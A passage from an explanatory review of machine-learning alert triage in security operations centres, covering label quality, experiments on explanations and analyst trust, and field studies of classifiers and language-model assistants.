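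An analyst's comment can inform modelling choices that a label can't. If an analyst writes that the backup account's password had expired, the data scientists may realise that the model needs password-expiry dates as a feature. The label "benign" would only add one more example of a harmless transfer. Sopan names no feature, label or threshold that the data scientists changed after a comment, so it is unclear how much comments shaped the model at FireEye. The team did choose a random forest to keep the model explainable, and showed analysts only features that a person could understand.

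FireEye's analysts saw the model's verdict before they recorded their own. Suppose a model is wrong about ten alerts in 100, and the analysts' only mistakes are the model's errors that they fail to correct. They would correct eight of those errors if they worked without the model, but only four after seeing its verdict. The labels would then contain six errors instead of two. Yet the model's verdicts would match 96% of the labels instead of 92%, so the team would think the model had improved. If the team retrained the model on those labels, it would be teaching the model to repeat some of its own mistakes.

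Labels can also be wrong when no model is involved. As mentioned earlier, tier-1 analysts vary greatly in how they judge alerts, and some work under pressure to report anything suspicious. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) points out that analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks see little of their clients' business processes and keep switching between clients. They may label thousands of alerts without the local knowledge that the labels are supposed to capture.

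Overloaded analysts also cope by using broad suppression rules, skimming alerts by severity and relying too heavily on a tool's own severity scores, according to Ndichu and colleagues. When an analyst closes every "low" alert at the end of a shift, the recorded decisions reflect the vendor's ratings rather than her own judgment.

An analyst's correct decisions can still leave misleading records. In the supercomputing centre's database intrusion, a single attack produced 1,069 alerts. An analyst might sensibly escalate the first and close the other 1,068 as duplicates. If the ticket system stores only "escalated" or "closed", a model trained on its records would learn from 1,068 alerts about a real attack as if they were harmless.

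In their definitions, Ndichu and colleagues distinguish between what an alert actually was, how the analyst labelled it, and whether anyone made a decision about it. Many datasets merge the last two by recording unopened alerts as if an analyst had judged them harmless.

### How wrong closures hide an attack

Suppose an intruder steals the password to a company's nightly backup account and uses it to copy files. Over a year, the company gets 200 alerts about large transfers under that account, 196 caused by the backup and four by the intruder. Analysts close all 200 because the transfers look alike and the backup is nearly always the cause.

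The team then trains a classifier on the year's closures and sets its software to hide any kind of alert that the classifier gives less than a 0.2% chance of being an attack, the threshold from the earlier cost example. The training data contain 200 alerts of the kind described above, none labelled as an attack, so the classifier gives them a probability close to zero. The software then hides these alerts, even though 2% of them are attacks, ten times the threshold.

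The next year, the intruder copies files four more times, and no analyst sees the alerts. The team also loses the chance to correct the model, because analysts can't label alerts they don't receive. Meanwhile, the queue is shorter, and if the team tests the classifier on closures held back from training, the classifier's output matches the analysts' decision on every backup alert.

If an analyst had recognised just one of the original four thefts, the recorded share of attacks would have been 0.5%, and the alerts would have stayed in the queue. A cautious team might have waited for the 1,500 or so harmless alerts that the earlier calculation required, but this would have helped only if analysts recognised some of the thefts. If they had made the same mistake throughout 2,000 closures, the share of attacks would have seemed safely below 0.2% when it was still 2%.

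AI² would offer limited protection here. It fills half its list with unusual users regardless of what the classifier has learned, but an intruder who copies about as much data as the backup does, at about the same hour, would not appear unusual to it.

### Checking the labels

The most direct remedy is a blind second review, in which another analyst judges a sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict or the model's score. This is best done before the team lets a model suppress a kind of alert. If the second analyst reviews 20 of the 200 backup alerts at random, the chance of including at least one of the four thefts is 35%. Reviewing 100 alerts raises the chance to 94% and takes about 33 hours. That is a lot of work for one kind of alert, but if the model didn't suppress these alerts, the team would spend twice as long on them every year.

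The second analyst also needs better evidence than the first had. If both look only at the account name and the size of the transfer, they will probably make the same mistake. She could compare each transfer with the backup program's log and find that four did not come from the program.

A team that uses second reviews to measure how far its analysts agree should allow for chance. Two analysts who each escalate 5% of alerts completely at random will still agree on 90.5% of them, because both close most alerts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

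$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of alerts on which the analysts agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. If the two agree on 92% of alerts, kappa is only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model trained on their verdicts would be learning largely from noise about which alerts to escalate.

Simpler measures would prevent some of the errors. The ticket system can offer separate reasons for closing an alert, such as "known harmless cause", "duplicate" and "not investigated", and the team can leave alerts marked "not investigated" out of the training data. The system can also have analysts record their own verdict before it shows them the model's. Singh and colleagues note that holding back a recommendation like this can lead people, experienced analysts in particular, to make too little use of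 good advice.

Incident responders' verdicts are usually better labels than tier-1 closures, because responders investigate for longer. However, responders see only escalated alerts, so their verdicts can correct false alarms but not alerts that analysts wrongly closed as harmless. When the team discovers an intrusion, it should relabel every alert the intruder caused, including those that analysts closed months earlier.

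A team can also stage attacks, so that it knows their true labels. In the backup example, a colleague could copy forty gigabytes under the backup account, and the team could check whether the alert reached an analyst. This test would have exposed the suppression on the first night. Staged attacks cover only what somebody thinks of trying, so the team should also keep sending analysts a small random share of the alerts that the model suppresses.

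### What a replay leaves out

With recorded data, researchers can test several systems on the same alerts and repeat a test after changing something. Ndichu and colleagues also want researchers to report how an alert filter's performance changes over time, and recorded data are enough for that.

A test on recorded data can't show how a system's choices change the labels it later receives. In the AI² test, the correct label was presumably already available for any user the system selected, whereas a live analyst has to work it out and may give up or guess. In a replay, an attack also counts as found once it appears among the 200 users selected that day. In practice, an analyst still has to recognise it, perhaps after checking 150 harmless users, and Ndichu and colleagues list falling accuracy during a shift as a sign of alert fatigue.

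Attackers may also respond to the system. Someone who abuses promotional codes, for example, may change tactics after the platform closes a few accounts, but the behavior recorded in old logs is fixed. The test on those logs therefore provides little evidence of how quickly daily retraining would catch up with attackers who adapt.

A team can test a new model in conditions closer to live use by running it silently beside existing tools for a month and comparing its verdicts with the conclusions analysts reach independently. The test would show whether the model can handle current alerts and attackers, but not how analysts would respond to its output, because they would not have seen it.

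## Controlled experiments on analysts' decisions

Unlike silent trials, controlled experiments can show how people respond to a tool's verdicts and explanations. In one experiment with 139 people who knew about security, explanations lowered trust in the tool and did not improve decisions. Whether the lower trust was harmful depends on how often the tool was wrong and which of its verdicts people overruled.

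### Lower trust, same performance

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) had participants use an AI tool to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Each person used only one version of the tool, with or without explanations. Those who received explanations reported less trust in the tool afterwards. They did not find the work more demanding, but they did not perform better.

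Participants' comments suggest that they judged domains by their own criteria. The researchers think that seeing the tool's decision boundaries may have made its verdicts seem more ambiguous. For example, a tool might block a domain registered 29 days ago and show that it would have allowed one registered 31 days ago. An analyst who cares more about who registered the domain may find this arbitrary, even if the tool is usually right.

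Trusting a tool less is an improvement when the tool is wrong, so the lower trust does not mean that the explanations did harm. Suppose a tool gives verdicts on 100 domains and is right about 80 of them. The last three analysts below each overrule it 20 times.

| What the analyst does | Right verdicts followed, of 80 | Wrong verdicts overruled, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
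| Follows every verdict | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules 20 verdicts at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrules 10 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Overrules 4 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones | 76 | 16 | 92 |

These three might give identical answers on a trust questionnaire, although one does much worse than the analyst who follows every verdict and another does much better. Roch and colleagues found lower trust with unchanged performance. That matches the third analyst, but it also matches someone who doubts the tool and follows every verdict anyway, as the study's title suggests. These two need different help, because the third analyst already catches half of the tool's mistakes and needs to stop overruling it when it is right, while the doubter has yet to act on her doubts.

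Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. If explanations led participants to block five more malicious domains and five more harmless ones, their accuracy would stay the same, but most companies would welcome the change.

Three of the four researchers had also worked on the interviews about autonomy described earlier, in which experts wanted to know how a tool had reached its result. The experiment doesn't show that those experts were wrong to ask, because it is useful to learn that a tool uses weak criteria, even if that doesn't help an analyst with the next domain.

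Less expert users have responded differently. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) describes a browser extension that explains why a web page looks like phishing. In a test with 150 participants, one group saw generic warnings and the other saw warnings with explanations. People who saw the explanations trusted the warnings more, understood the signs of phishing better and correctly identified more phishing, even when no warning appeared. The gains were largest among people who had known the least about security.

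That last result suggests the explanations helped mainly by teaching. A beginner who learns to check the spelling of a web address can do so on later pages even without the tool, but an analyst probably already knows to do it. The two experiments also used different tools and tasks, so expertise may not fully explain their opposite results. A direct test would give beginners and experts the same explanations.

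### How much explanations usually add

Experiments in other fields suggest that any improvement from explanations is likely to be small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, people who received an AI recommendation with an explanation outperformed those who received only the recommendation by 0.09 standard deviations.

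The standard deviation measures how much people's accuracy varies. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden's experiment on alert triage, it was 12 percentage points in one group and 16 in the other. With that much variation, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations means about one more correct decision per 100 alerts. Haag also compared people who had both a recommendation and an explanation with people who had no help. The difference was 0.52 standard deviations, or six to eight more correct decisions per 100 alerts, so most of the benefit seems to come from the recommendation.

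Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for flaws such as poorly described random assignment. The gain was 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk, but only 0.05 in the 17 with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Even if Roch and colleagues divided their 139 participants into just two equal groups, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.47 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, they would have needed about 1,900 people in each group. Their experiment is therefore evidence against a large improvement in performance, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

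Even a small improvement could be worth having. If ten analysts together open 240 alerts a day and spend 30 seconds on each explanation, they lose two hours, enough time for six 20-minute investigations. One more correct decision per 100 alerts gives them 2.4 a day. If a missed attack costs as much as 500 investigations, as assumed earlier, the explanations break even when one in 200 of those extra correct decisions catches an attack. This calculation matters only if the improvement is real, which the better studies leave in doubt.

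Haag found that no type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the tool to give a different verdict. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. A counterfactual, for example, may be very useful to someone trying to learn how the model behaves but of no use to someone sorting alerts quickly.

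### Comparing styles of explanation

Counterfactuals did much better in a small experiment by Rajhans (2025), a senior manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

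| | Confidence score | Short written reasons | Counterfactual | Score, with reasons on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Twenty-four people each judged four alerts per display, so each percentage in the first row comes from 96 decisions. The best display led to about 79 correct decisions and the worst to about 62. Everyone saw some form of explanation or score, so the experiment can't show whether any of them led to better decisions than a recommendation alone.

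Trust and accuracy both rose with the better displays, but this does not show that the displays helped people trust the tool appropriately. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation and doesn't compare their trust with the tool's accuracy. If the tool was correct on 90% of the alerts, any display that persuaded people to follow it more often would have raised both trust and accuracy. If it was correct on 70%, participants who reached 82% accuracy must have corrected many of its mistakes. Rajhans does not report how often the tool was correct, so either explanation is possible.

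After reading an explanation, people in the experiment changed their first judgement on 23% of alerts with the combined display and 12% with the confidence score alone. Rajhans describes the changes with the combined display as justified, but the figures cover every change, including any from a right answer to a wrong one.

The times in the table show how much this task differs from an analyst's normal work. A participant who decides in 20 seconds reads only what is on the screen. In a SOC, an analyst would also look up information missing from the alert, and an explanation might help by pointing her to it. An experiment that gives participants no records to open cannot detect that benefit.

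There is even less evidence on how confidence scores affect analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir only simulated analysts' responses to the scores. They have proposed a study with people, but until someone runs it, nobody knows whether analysts behave as assumed in the simulation.

### More false alarms

Layman and Roden varied the mix of alarms but not the information about each one. They analysed the decisions of 51 people, recruited from computer security courses, the IT security office and email lists at a US university. Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate each of 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user appears to log in from two distant places within a short time. In one example, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Harmless causes included virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user seem to be in another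 country. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes the software and the data, the researchers based the dataset of alarms on real cases.

One group received 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other received 7 real and 43 false. Nobody told the participants how reliable the detector was or whether their decisions were correct, though they had a playbook that explained how to judge an alarm.

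| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time to finish (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden conclude that a false-alarm rate of 50% would make analysts significantly more accurate. However, the two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions, despite the large drop from 80% to 33%. The averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of the false alarms it saw and the second about 23%, so the second group was no worse at judging false alarms.

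Nearly all of the drop comes from the base rate. If the first group had received the second group's alarms and judged them as before, it would have escalated five or six of the seven real ones and about 12 of the 43 false ones. About 31% of its escalations would then have been real, close to the 33% in the second group. Senior analysts would still notice the difference, because two in three of the alarms escalated to them would waste their time. But training the junior analysts would be the wrong remedy, since their judgement had not got worse.

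The effect on missed attacks is less certain. The medians were similar. On average, the second group escalated 69% of real alarms and the first group 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms, so missing one lowered their score by 14 percentage points, and a real decline could have gone undetected. Layman and Roden also cite a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The false alarm rate in many SOCs may be closer to 99% than to the second group's 86%.

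Layman and Roden offer two possible reasons why the second group took longer. People may check more carefully when a system seems unreliable, or they may need to see enough real attacks to learn what one looks like. A third possibility is that false alarms take longer to judge. If everyone in both groups spent about eight seconds on a real alarm and 24 on a false one, the averages would match the measured ones. The researchers recommend comparing the times for real and false alarms, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

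### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when that output is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what the machine recommended and whether the recommendation was wrong. Some studies that discuss the bias lack one or both of these facts.

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), 11 master's students answered security questions without help, and 10 others could use any language model they liked. The questions resembled those in a professional certification exam and covered topics such as phishing, passwords and suspicious logins. The researchers describe the sessions as exploratory focus groups and do not report assigning students at random.

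Students with access to a model usually did better than those without. The widest gap was on a harmless email, which 88% of students with access recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of those without access. But on one hard question, several students with access chose the wrong defence. Pekaric and colleagues link such results to automation bias, but a student with a wrong answer may have followed bad advice, ignored good advice or not asked the model at all. The researchers noticed that some students did not use a model on the harder tasks.

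They also suggest that language models mostly benefit resilient people, meaning those who say they recover quickly from stress. Resilience correlated with accuracy at 0.86 among students with access to a model and at 0.49 among those without. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

A more worrying finding for a SOC is that students with access to a model gave more similar answers. For instance, 70% of them recommended training to prevent phishing, compared with 27% of the others. The similarity did no harm there because training is sensible advice. But if two analysts ask the same assistant about an alert, the second review is no longer independent. Both may repeat the assistant's mistake, and the team will take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

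People can also follow advice they don't believe. The title of *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise on security policy, describes this reliance without trust. The researchers used early tasks to build participants' trust and examined how task complexity affects it. When a task is too complex for users to judge the answer, they have little basis for deciding whether to follow it except their trust in the tool. Making answers easier to verify would give them another.

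### Early mistakes and confident wording

A tool's first few recommendations may affect people's trust in it more than later ones. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants, not all of them security analysts, triaged a series of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. Others saw a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking and overruling the tool, even after it improved.

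The researchers interpret this as a lasting effect of the early mistake, but they also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way each time, so everyone was shown the early mistake. Perhaps the sceptics were the ones who noticed it. People who notice mistakes may be more careful from the start, and would have overruled the tool more often anyway. A better test would show the mistake early to half the participants, chosen at random, and late to the rest. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or any statistical tests, so the size and reliability of the difference are also unknown.

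Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the tool phrased them assertively, and some mentioned its tone when they explained their decisions. This finding also needs confirmation, but a team that can edit its assistant's instructions could easily act on it by requiring cautious wording whenever the evidence is thin. Analysts could then infer something about the strength of the evidence from the wording, which they can't do if every recommendation is worded with the same confidence.

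Telling people how accurate a tool is may not be enough to produce good decisions. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people learned that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and then followed it about that often. If they chose at random which alarms to overrule, they would be right 62.5% of the time with the 75% accurate system, less often than if they had followed every alarm.

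Information about how developers built a tool can also change how much people trust it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* cites work by Chen and Sundar, who found that people trusted an AI system more if they believed that its training data and labelling were trustworthy. They lost that trust when the system's performance was clearly biased. A vendor could therefore increase trust with a reassuring description of its data, without improving the model.

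### Measuring decisions as well as trust

Trust questionnaires can combine several different attitudes. When Singh and colleagues tested ContextBuddy, they asked participants to rate statements on a seven-point scale, including "I can trust the AI", "I am wary of the AI" and "I am familiar with the AI". Familiarity probably grows with use, even if the tool is poor. Wariness normally counts as a lack of trust, but it can be a good trait in an analyst. Participants classified the most alerts correctly when they used the view whose explanations they trusted slightly less.

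*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives a general warning in its title. One remedy is to record what people do as well as what they think. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) compared phishing warnings written by language models with warnings written by people, and measured both how much participants trusted the warnings and how often they still clicked on the phishing links. Using both measures lets researchers check whether the warnings people trust also protect them.

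In a SOC, the equivalent of the click is following a wrong recommendation. A team could test whether explanations reduce this error by using 60 old alerts whose causes it has since established, including 15 on which the tool was wrong. Ten analysts who had not seen the alerts before would judge all 60. Five would see explanations for one half of the alerts, and the other five would see them for the other half. The team could then compare how often analysts overruled the tool when it was wrong, with and without explanations, and check that explanations did not also make them overrule it more often when it was right.

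This would give about 75 decisions on wrong recommendations with explanations and 75 without. If analysts caught 40% of the tool's mistakes without explanations, the team could reliably detect a rise to about 63% with explanations, but would probably miss a rise to 50%. At 20 minutes per alert, the experiment would take 200 hours of analysts' time, which helps explain why researchers often recruit students and use tasks that take seconds.

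The team would also need to decide how often the tool is wrong. In this example it is wrong on a quarter of the alerts, which may make analysts more suspicious than they are during a normal shift. If the team used a more typical error rate of 10%, it would need 150 alerts to include the same 15 mistakes, and the experiment would take 500 hours.

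## Explained classifiers observed at work

Logging analysts' clicks takes none of their time and can show whether they open explanations during a normal shift. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, did this for a classifier of suspicious files and found that analysts seldom opened the explanations. The people who maintained the classifier had more use for them. This study and an earlier one with US Navy analysts are both small and predate today's language-model assistants, but some of the obstacles in these studies would not appear in an experiment where people judge an alert in 20 seconds.

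### Before and after a new explanation

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues followed eleven analysts at a large company, who took weekly turns as the main incident responder. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The analysts used these labels along with other evidence to decide whether to promote an alert to an "event", which meant a deeper investigation.

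The analysts already had a display that explained the classifier's verdicts, but they could not understand it quickly. The researchers introduced a chart of the ten features that most influenced each verdict, calculated with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. Red bars showed features that pushed the verdict towards malicious, and green bars showed features that pushed it towards benign. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over the whole study, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

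| | Old explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Days of logs | 36 | 43 |
| Alerts promoted to events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events in which analyst and classifier agreed, where the classifier gave a definite verdict | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Average time open, for events with an opened explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The researchers say analysts rarely used the new chart, but their published counts cover only the 17 events. The other 2,817 alerts are arguably more interesting, because an explanation might be most useful when it lets an analyst close an alert without promoting it.

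Even the event counts are too small to compare the two displays. Analysts opened the new chart in two of eight events, which is consistent with a long-run rate between 3% and 65% (95% confidence interval). If they opened it half the time on average, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing two or fewer openings in eight events.

The average times in the last row are also weak evidence, because each comes from two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day, perhaps without anyone working on it for most of that time. Across all the events that had closed, the median time fell from 40 minutes to about eight, but the new chart can't explain the drop, since nobody opened it in any of the four shortest events.

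The agreement rates also can't show whether explanations made analysts follow the classifier more often, because analysts had already agreed with it every time in the first period. It is also unclear whether they were following it at all, since the classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 files benign and analysts still promoted those alerts. If the researchers counted agreement at the end of each investigation, the figure mostly reflects how often the classifier's label matched the investigation's result. The paper's abstract says that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but its tables contain agreement rates and no measure of accuracy.

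Only one of the eleven analysts completed the questionnaire about trust. An earlier version of the paper, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), stated that the tools increased trust. The 2022 version states only that the tools were intended to increase trust, and one reply cannot support a stronger claim.

### Why analysts left it closed

The simplest of several reasons Nyre-Yu and colleagues give is the chart's location. Analysts recorded their decisions in an incident-tracking system, but the chart was in a collapsible menu in a separate file-scanning program. In one of the eight later events, nobody opened that program. The researchers had expected this difficulty and held a day of training, but some analysts missed the training and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

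The analysts also had easier evidence available. They could examine the suspicious file itself or read summaries that colleagues had designed around analysts' feedback. Other software had already removed the obvious malware, so the remaining files were hard cases on which detectors often gave conflicting results. Working out why one detector classified a file as it did is a slow way to learn whether the file is dangerous.

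Checking the detectors was also not part of the analysts' job. They could apply the same manual steps to every file, whichever tool had flagged it, and the researchers think this may have helped keep decisions consistent. Practitioners ask for explanations in interviews, but an analyst can want them to be available without having a reason to read one on a given day.

The researchers concluded that the analysts seemed to trust the classifier already. The logs are weak evidence of this, because analysts who ignore a classifier also have little reason to open its explanations. The researchers also report that analysts checked its output with their existing tools, which suggests that their trust had limits.

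Analysts may not have lost much by not opening the chart. *SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), the final report of the wider Sandia project, found that every explanation method it examined misrepresented the model to some extent. To save computing time, these methods assume that features vary independently or that their effects add up. Neither assumption is likely to be true in a file classifier. For example, a PDF's page count and file size usually rise together, and an embedded script may be suspicious only in a document that also opens a web link.

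Reading explanations also carries a risk. In an earlier experiment from the same project, reported in *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues asked people outside security teams to decide whether emails were spam, and always showed them a model's verdict. Showing seven features instead of three did not make them more accurate. When the model had missed a spam email, people were more likely to accept its verdict if they saw more explanation.

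### What the model's maintainers needed

At the company in the deployment study, most of the people who triaged alerts did not maintain the classifier. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of the classifier's maintainers for an hour each. One had helped create the models, another had worked as an analyst and tried to make the output more usable, and the third retrained the classifier every few weeks.

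Maintainers look for wrong predictions and borderline cases, determine whether each file was really malicious, and decide whether adding it to the training data would improve the model. They therefore have to question the classifier's reasoning, which the analysts did not do. Smith and colleagues similarly report that developers and maintainers found explanations useful for checking a model for obvious biases.

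All three maintainers still wanted the chart to show the classifier's confidence, and said it would be difficult to judge the output without it. A list of the ten most influential features can't replace that figure when a model uses hundreds. Suppose the ten bars add up to 0.4 towards malicious, while 300 features that the chart leaves out each contribute 0.002 towards benign. Those 300 add up to 0.6, so the features together favour benign, although the chart is mostly red. The researchers suggest displaying the total in each direction, which would at least show how close the decision was.

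The feature names were also a problem. An analyst who sees a large red bar beside "pdf text keyword view" can't tell what the classifier detected, and has to leave the chart to search the file for it. A maintainer may know what the name means, but also wants to know how much the feature matters across all files, which similar files the model has already classified, and whether the model needs a new feature.

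Analysts and maintainers need different kinds of transparency. An analyst with one suspicious PDF needs evidence she can check, so the most helpful change might be to link each bar in the Sandia chart to the part of the file behind it. A maintainer who wants to know why the classifier keeps misjudging invoices needs to see many files together and understand the modelling choices. The chart gave analysts information about the model when they wanted to know about the file, and it showed maintainers only one file at a time.

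The two groups also relied on each other in a way that could hide mistakes. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. Retraining on such decisions can teach a model to repeat its own mistakes. Maintainers sometimes repeated an investigation themselves, which could catch some of these mistakes.

### Navy analysts on a test range

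Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy analysts use two tools. The researchers, most of them from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran the study on the National Cyber Range, an isolated test network they set up with about 1,000 addresses and simulated users. One tool was a commercial malware detector, which they could not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. The other was Situ, a government tool that scores how unusual network traffic is.

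The analysts had 75 minutes with each tool and described their thinking aloud as they worked. Meanwhile, the researchers infected a machine, scanned the network from it, stole an administrator's credentials, moved to a second machine and copied data out.

On a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is average, Situ scored 65 and the malware detector 57. Many of the complaints had nothing to do with the machine learning or how it was explained. The malware detector had several similar pages with overlapping content, so analysts kept forgetting which page held what, and one "fought the GUI the entire hour". Situ showed the active search filters only in the web address, so analysts who wanted to change one had to start the search again.

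The malware detector gave each file a score from 1 to 10 and a confidence level, which was always 100%. One analyst found this suspicious and asked why anyone should trust the score. Oesch and colleagues attributed the distrust to an unclear understanding of how the tool produced the figure. But the analyst's suspicion was reasonable, because a confidence level that never changes can't help anyone, including the maintainers at the company that Sandia studied, tell a doubtful verdict from a sound one.

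Misunderstanding Situ led analysts to misuse it as well as doubt it. Some did not understand that unusual traffic is not always malicious, or did not know which unusual traffic to investigate first. One looked only at scores above a certain value and dismissed small transfers, which would help an intruder who steals a little data at a time. The researchers had explained the scores beforehand and answered questions, yet only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them.

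That analyst did best with Situ, identifying four attack actions, and was wrong in 43% of conclusions that something was malicious. The others identified one to three and were wrong in at least half of theirs. General ability does not seem to explain the difference, since the same analyst did worse than most with the malware detector. However, if the ranking were random, this analyst would still have had a one in six chance of coming first.

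On average, 57% of such conclusions were wrong with Situ and 28% with the malware detector. The comparison favours the malware detector, because analysts could avoid errors by reporting only the files it flagged, whereas with Situ they always had to decide what unusual traffic meant. Users of a tool like Situ probably need more understanding. They also need local knowledge, which nobody could have had about an artificial network. This may partly explain why experienced analysts did no better than new ones, which surprised the researchers. But with six people, only a correlation above about 0.8 would have been statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a substantial effect of experience.

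Despite the faults, all the analysts' comments about using Situ in their own SOCs were positive, as were more than 90% of those about the malware detector. But the analysts had spent little more than an hour with each tool.

### Evidence from later tools

Later work supports the Sandia researchers' explanation more than it tests their result. Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent survey arguing that explanations are more useful when built into analysts' existing workflow than when offered as separate widgets. They list weak integration among the most persistent barriers, along with explanations that do not correspond to security concepts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a related gap in the South Florida SOC, where existing tools supported individual lookups but analysts had to assemble evidence from several systems themselves.

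Even before the Sandia deployment, FireEye had placed its explanations better, in the web platform where analysts already investigated alerts. It also showed the prediction score that the Sandia maintainers' chart lacked. Sopan reports positive feedback from the company's analysts and says that the score gave them confidence in their decisions. This is a reason to try FireEye's arrangement, but it does not prove that the arrangement works, because there are no counts of how often the analysts looked at the explanations or how often the analysts were right.

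A closer comparison is *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built SHAP and LIME into a tool for analysts who test software. The model classified Python files by whether they contained machine-learning code, and the tool highlighted the words behind each classification. The researchers showed the tool to prospective users in informal demonstrations, so they could not observe whether people would use it at work.

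These users welcomed having some explanation, and one reasonably asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" or "print", which are common in Python programs. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the verdict while LIME marked the same word as evidence against it, which confused users. Some expected the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes automatically. Users found inspecting the highlighted words laborious and wanted something simpler that would not interrupt their work, much as the Sandia findings would suggest.

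Other recent tools have not yet been observed at work. *PROVEX* (2025) presents a system that explains alerts with a graph of what each program did, and evaluates the explanations using feedback from peers and the researchers' own analysis. It only envisions an analyst clicking on an alert to see the graph.

Few studies of any kind observe analysts at work. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, reviewed 55 papers with user studies, of which only seven used a field exercise and 34 used interviews. They then gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases built from the SOC's own alarms and asked for a verdict and a reason. The verdict was right in 83% of answers, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause. In at least 44% of answers, then, the analyst reached the right verdict without giving the actual cause.

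The participants had all the necessary tools, but some still complained that information was missing. In one case, a machine had set off 15 alarms by scanning the network. The analysts could have learned from the asset database that it was the company's own vulnerability scanner, running on schedule. As with the "drop table" alarms, feature attribution would not have helped much.

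## Language-model assistants observed at work

Few analysts at the company in the Sandia study opened the classifier's explanations, but analysts elsewhere have used language-model assistants regularly. They mostly use the assistants to interpret technical material, gather evidence and draft text, and make the decision about the alert themselves. These findings come largely from logs and tickets produced on real shifts, which are good evidence of what analysts did but much weaker evidence of whether they decided correctly, because nobody independently checked their decisions.

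### What analysts asked a chatbot

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems around the clock, and had volunteered to try the tool. About 31% of the queries were about commands. Typically, an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rephrasing an incident description, and 11% were about scripts and search patterns.

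Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers conclude that most analysts want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that supported the research, draws the same conclusion in its statement *AI cybersecurity study*.

Analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for verdicts, though, because it had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy forbade analysts to enter confidential data. It could explain a command, but it couldn't find out whose computer had run it or whether an administrator had scheduled it. Analysts might ask for verdicts more often if an assistant could look those things up.

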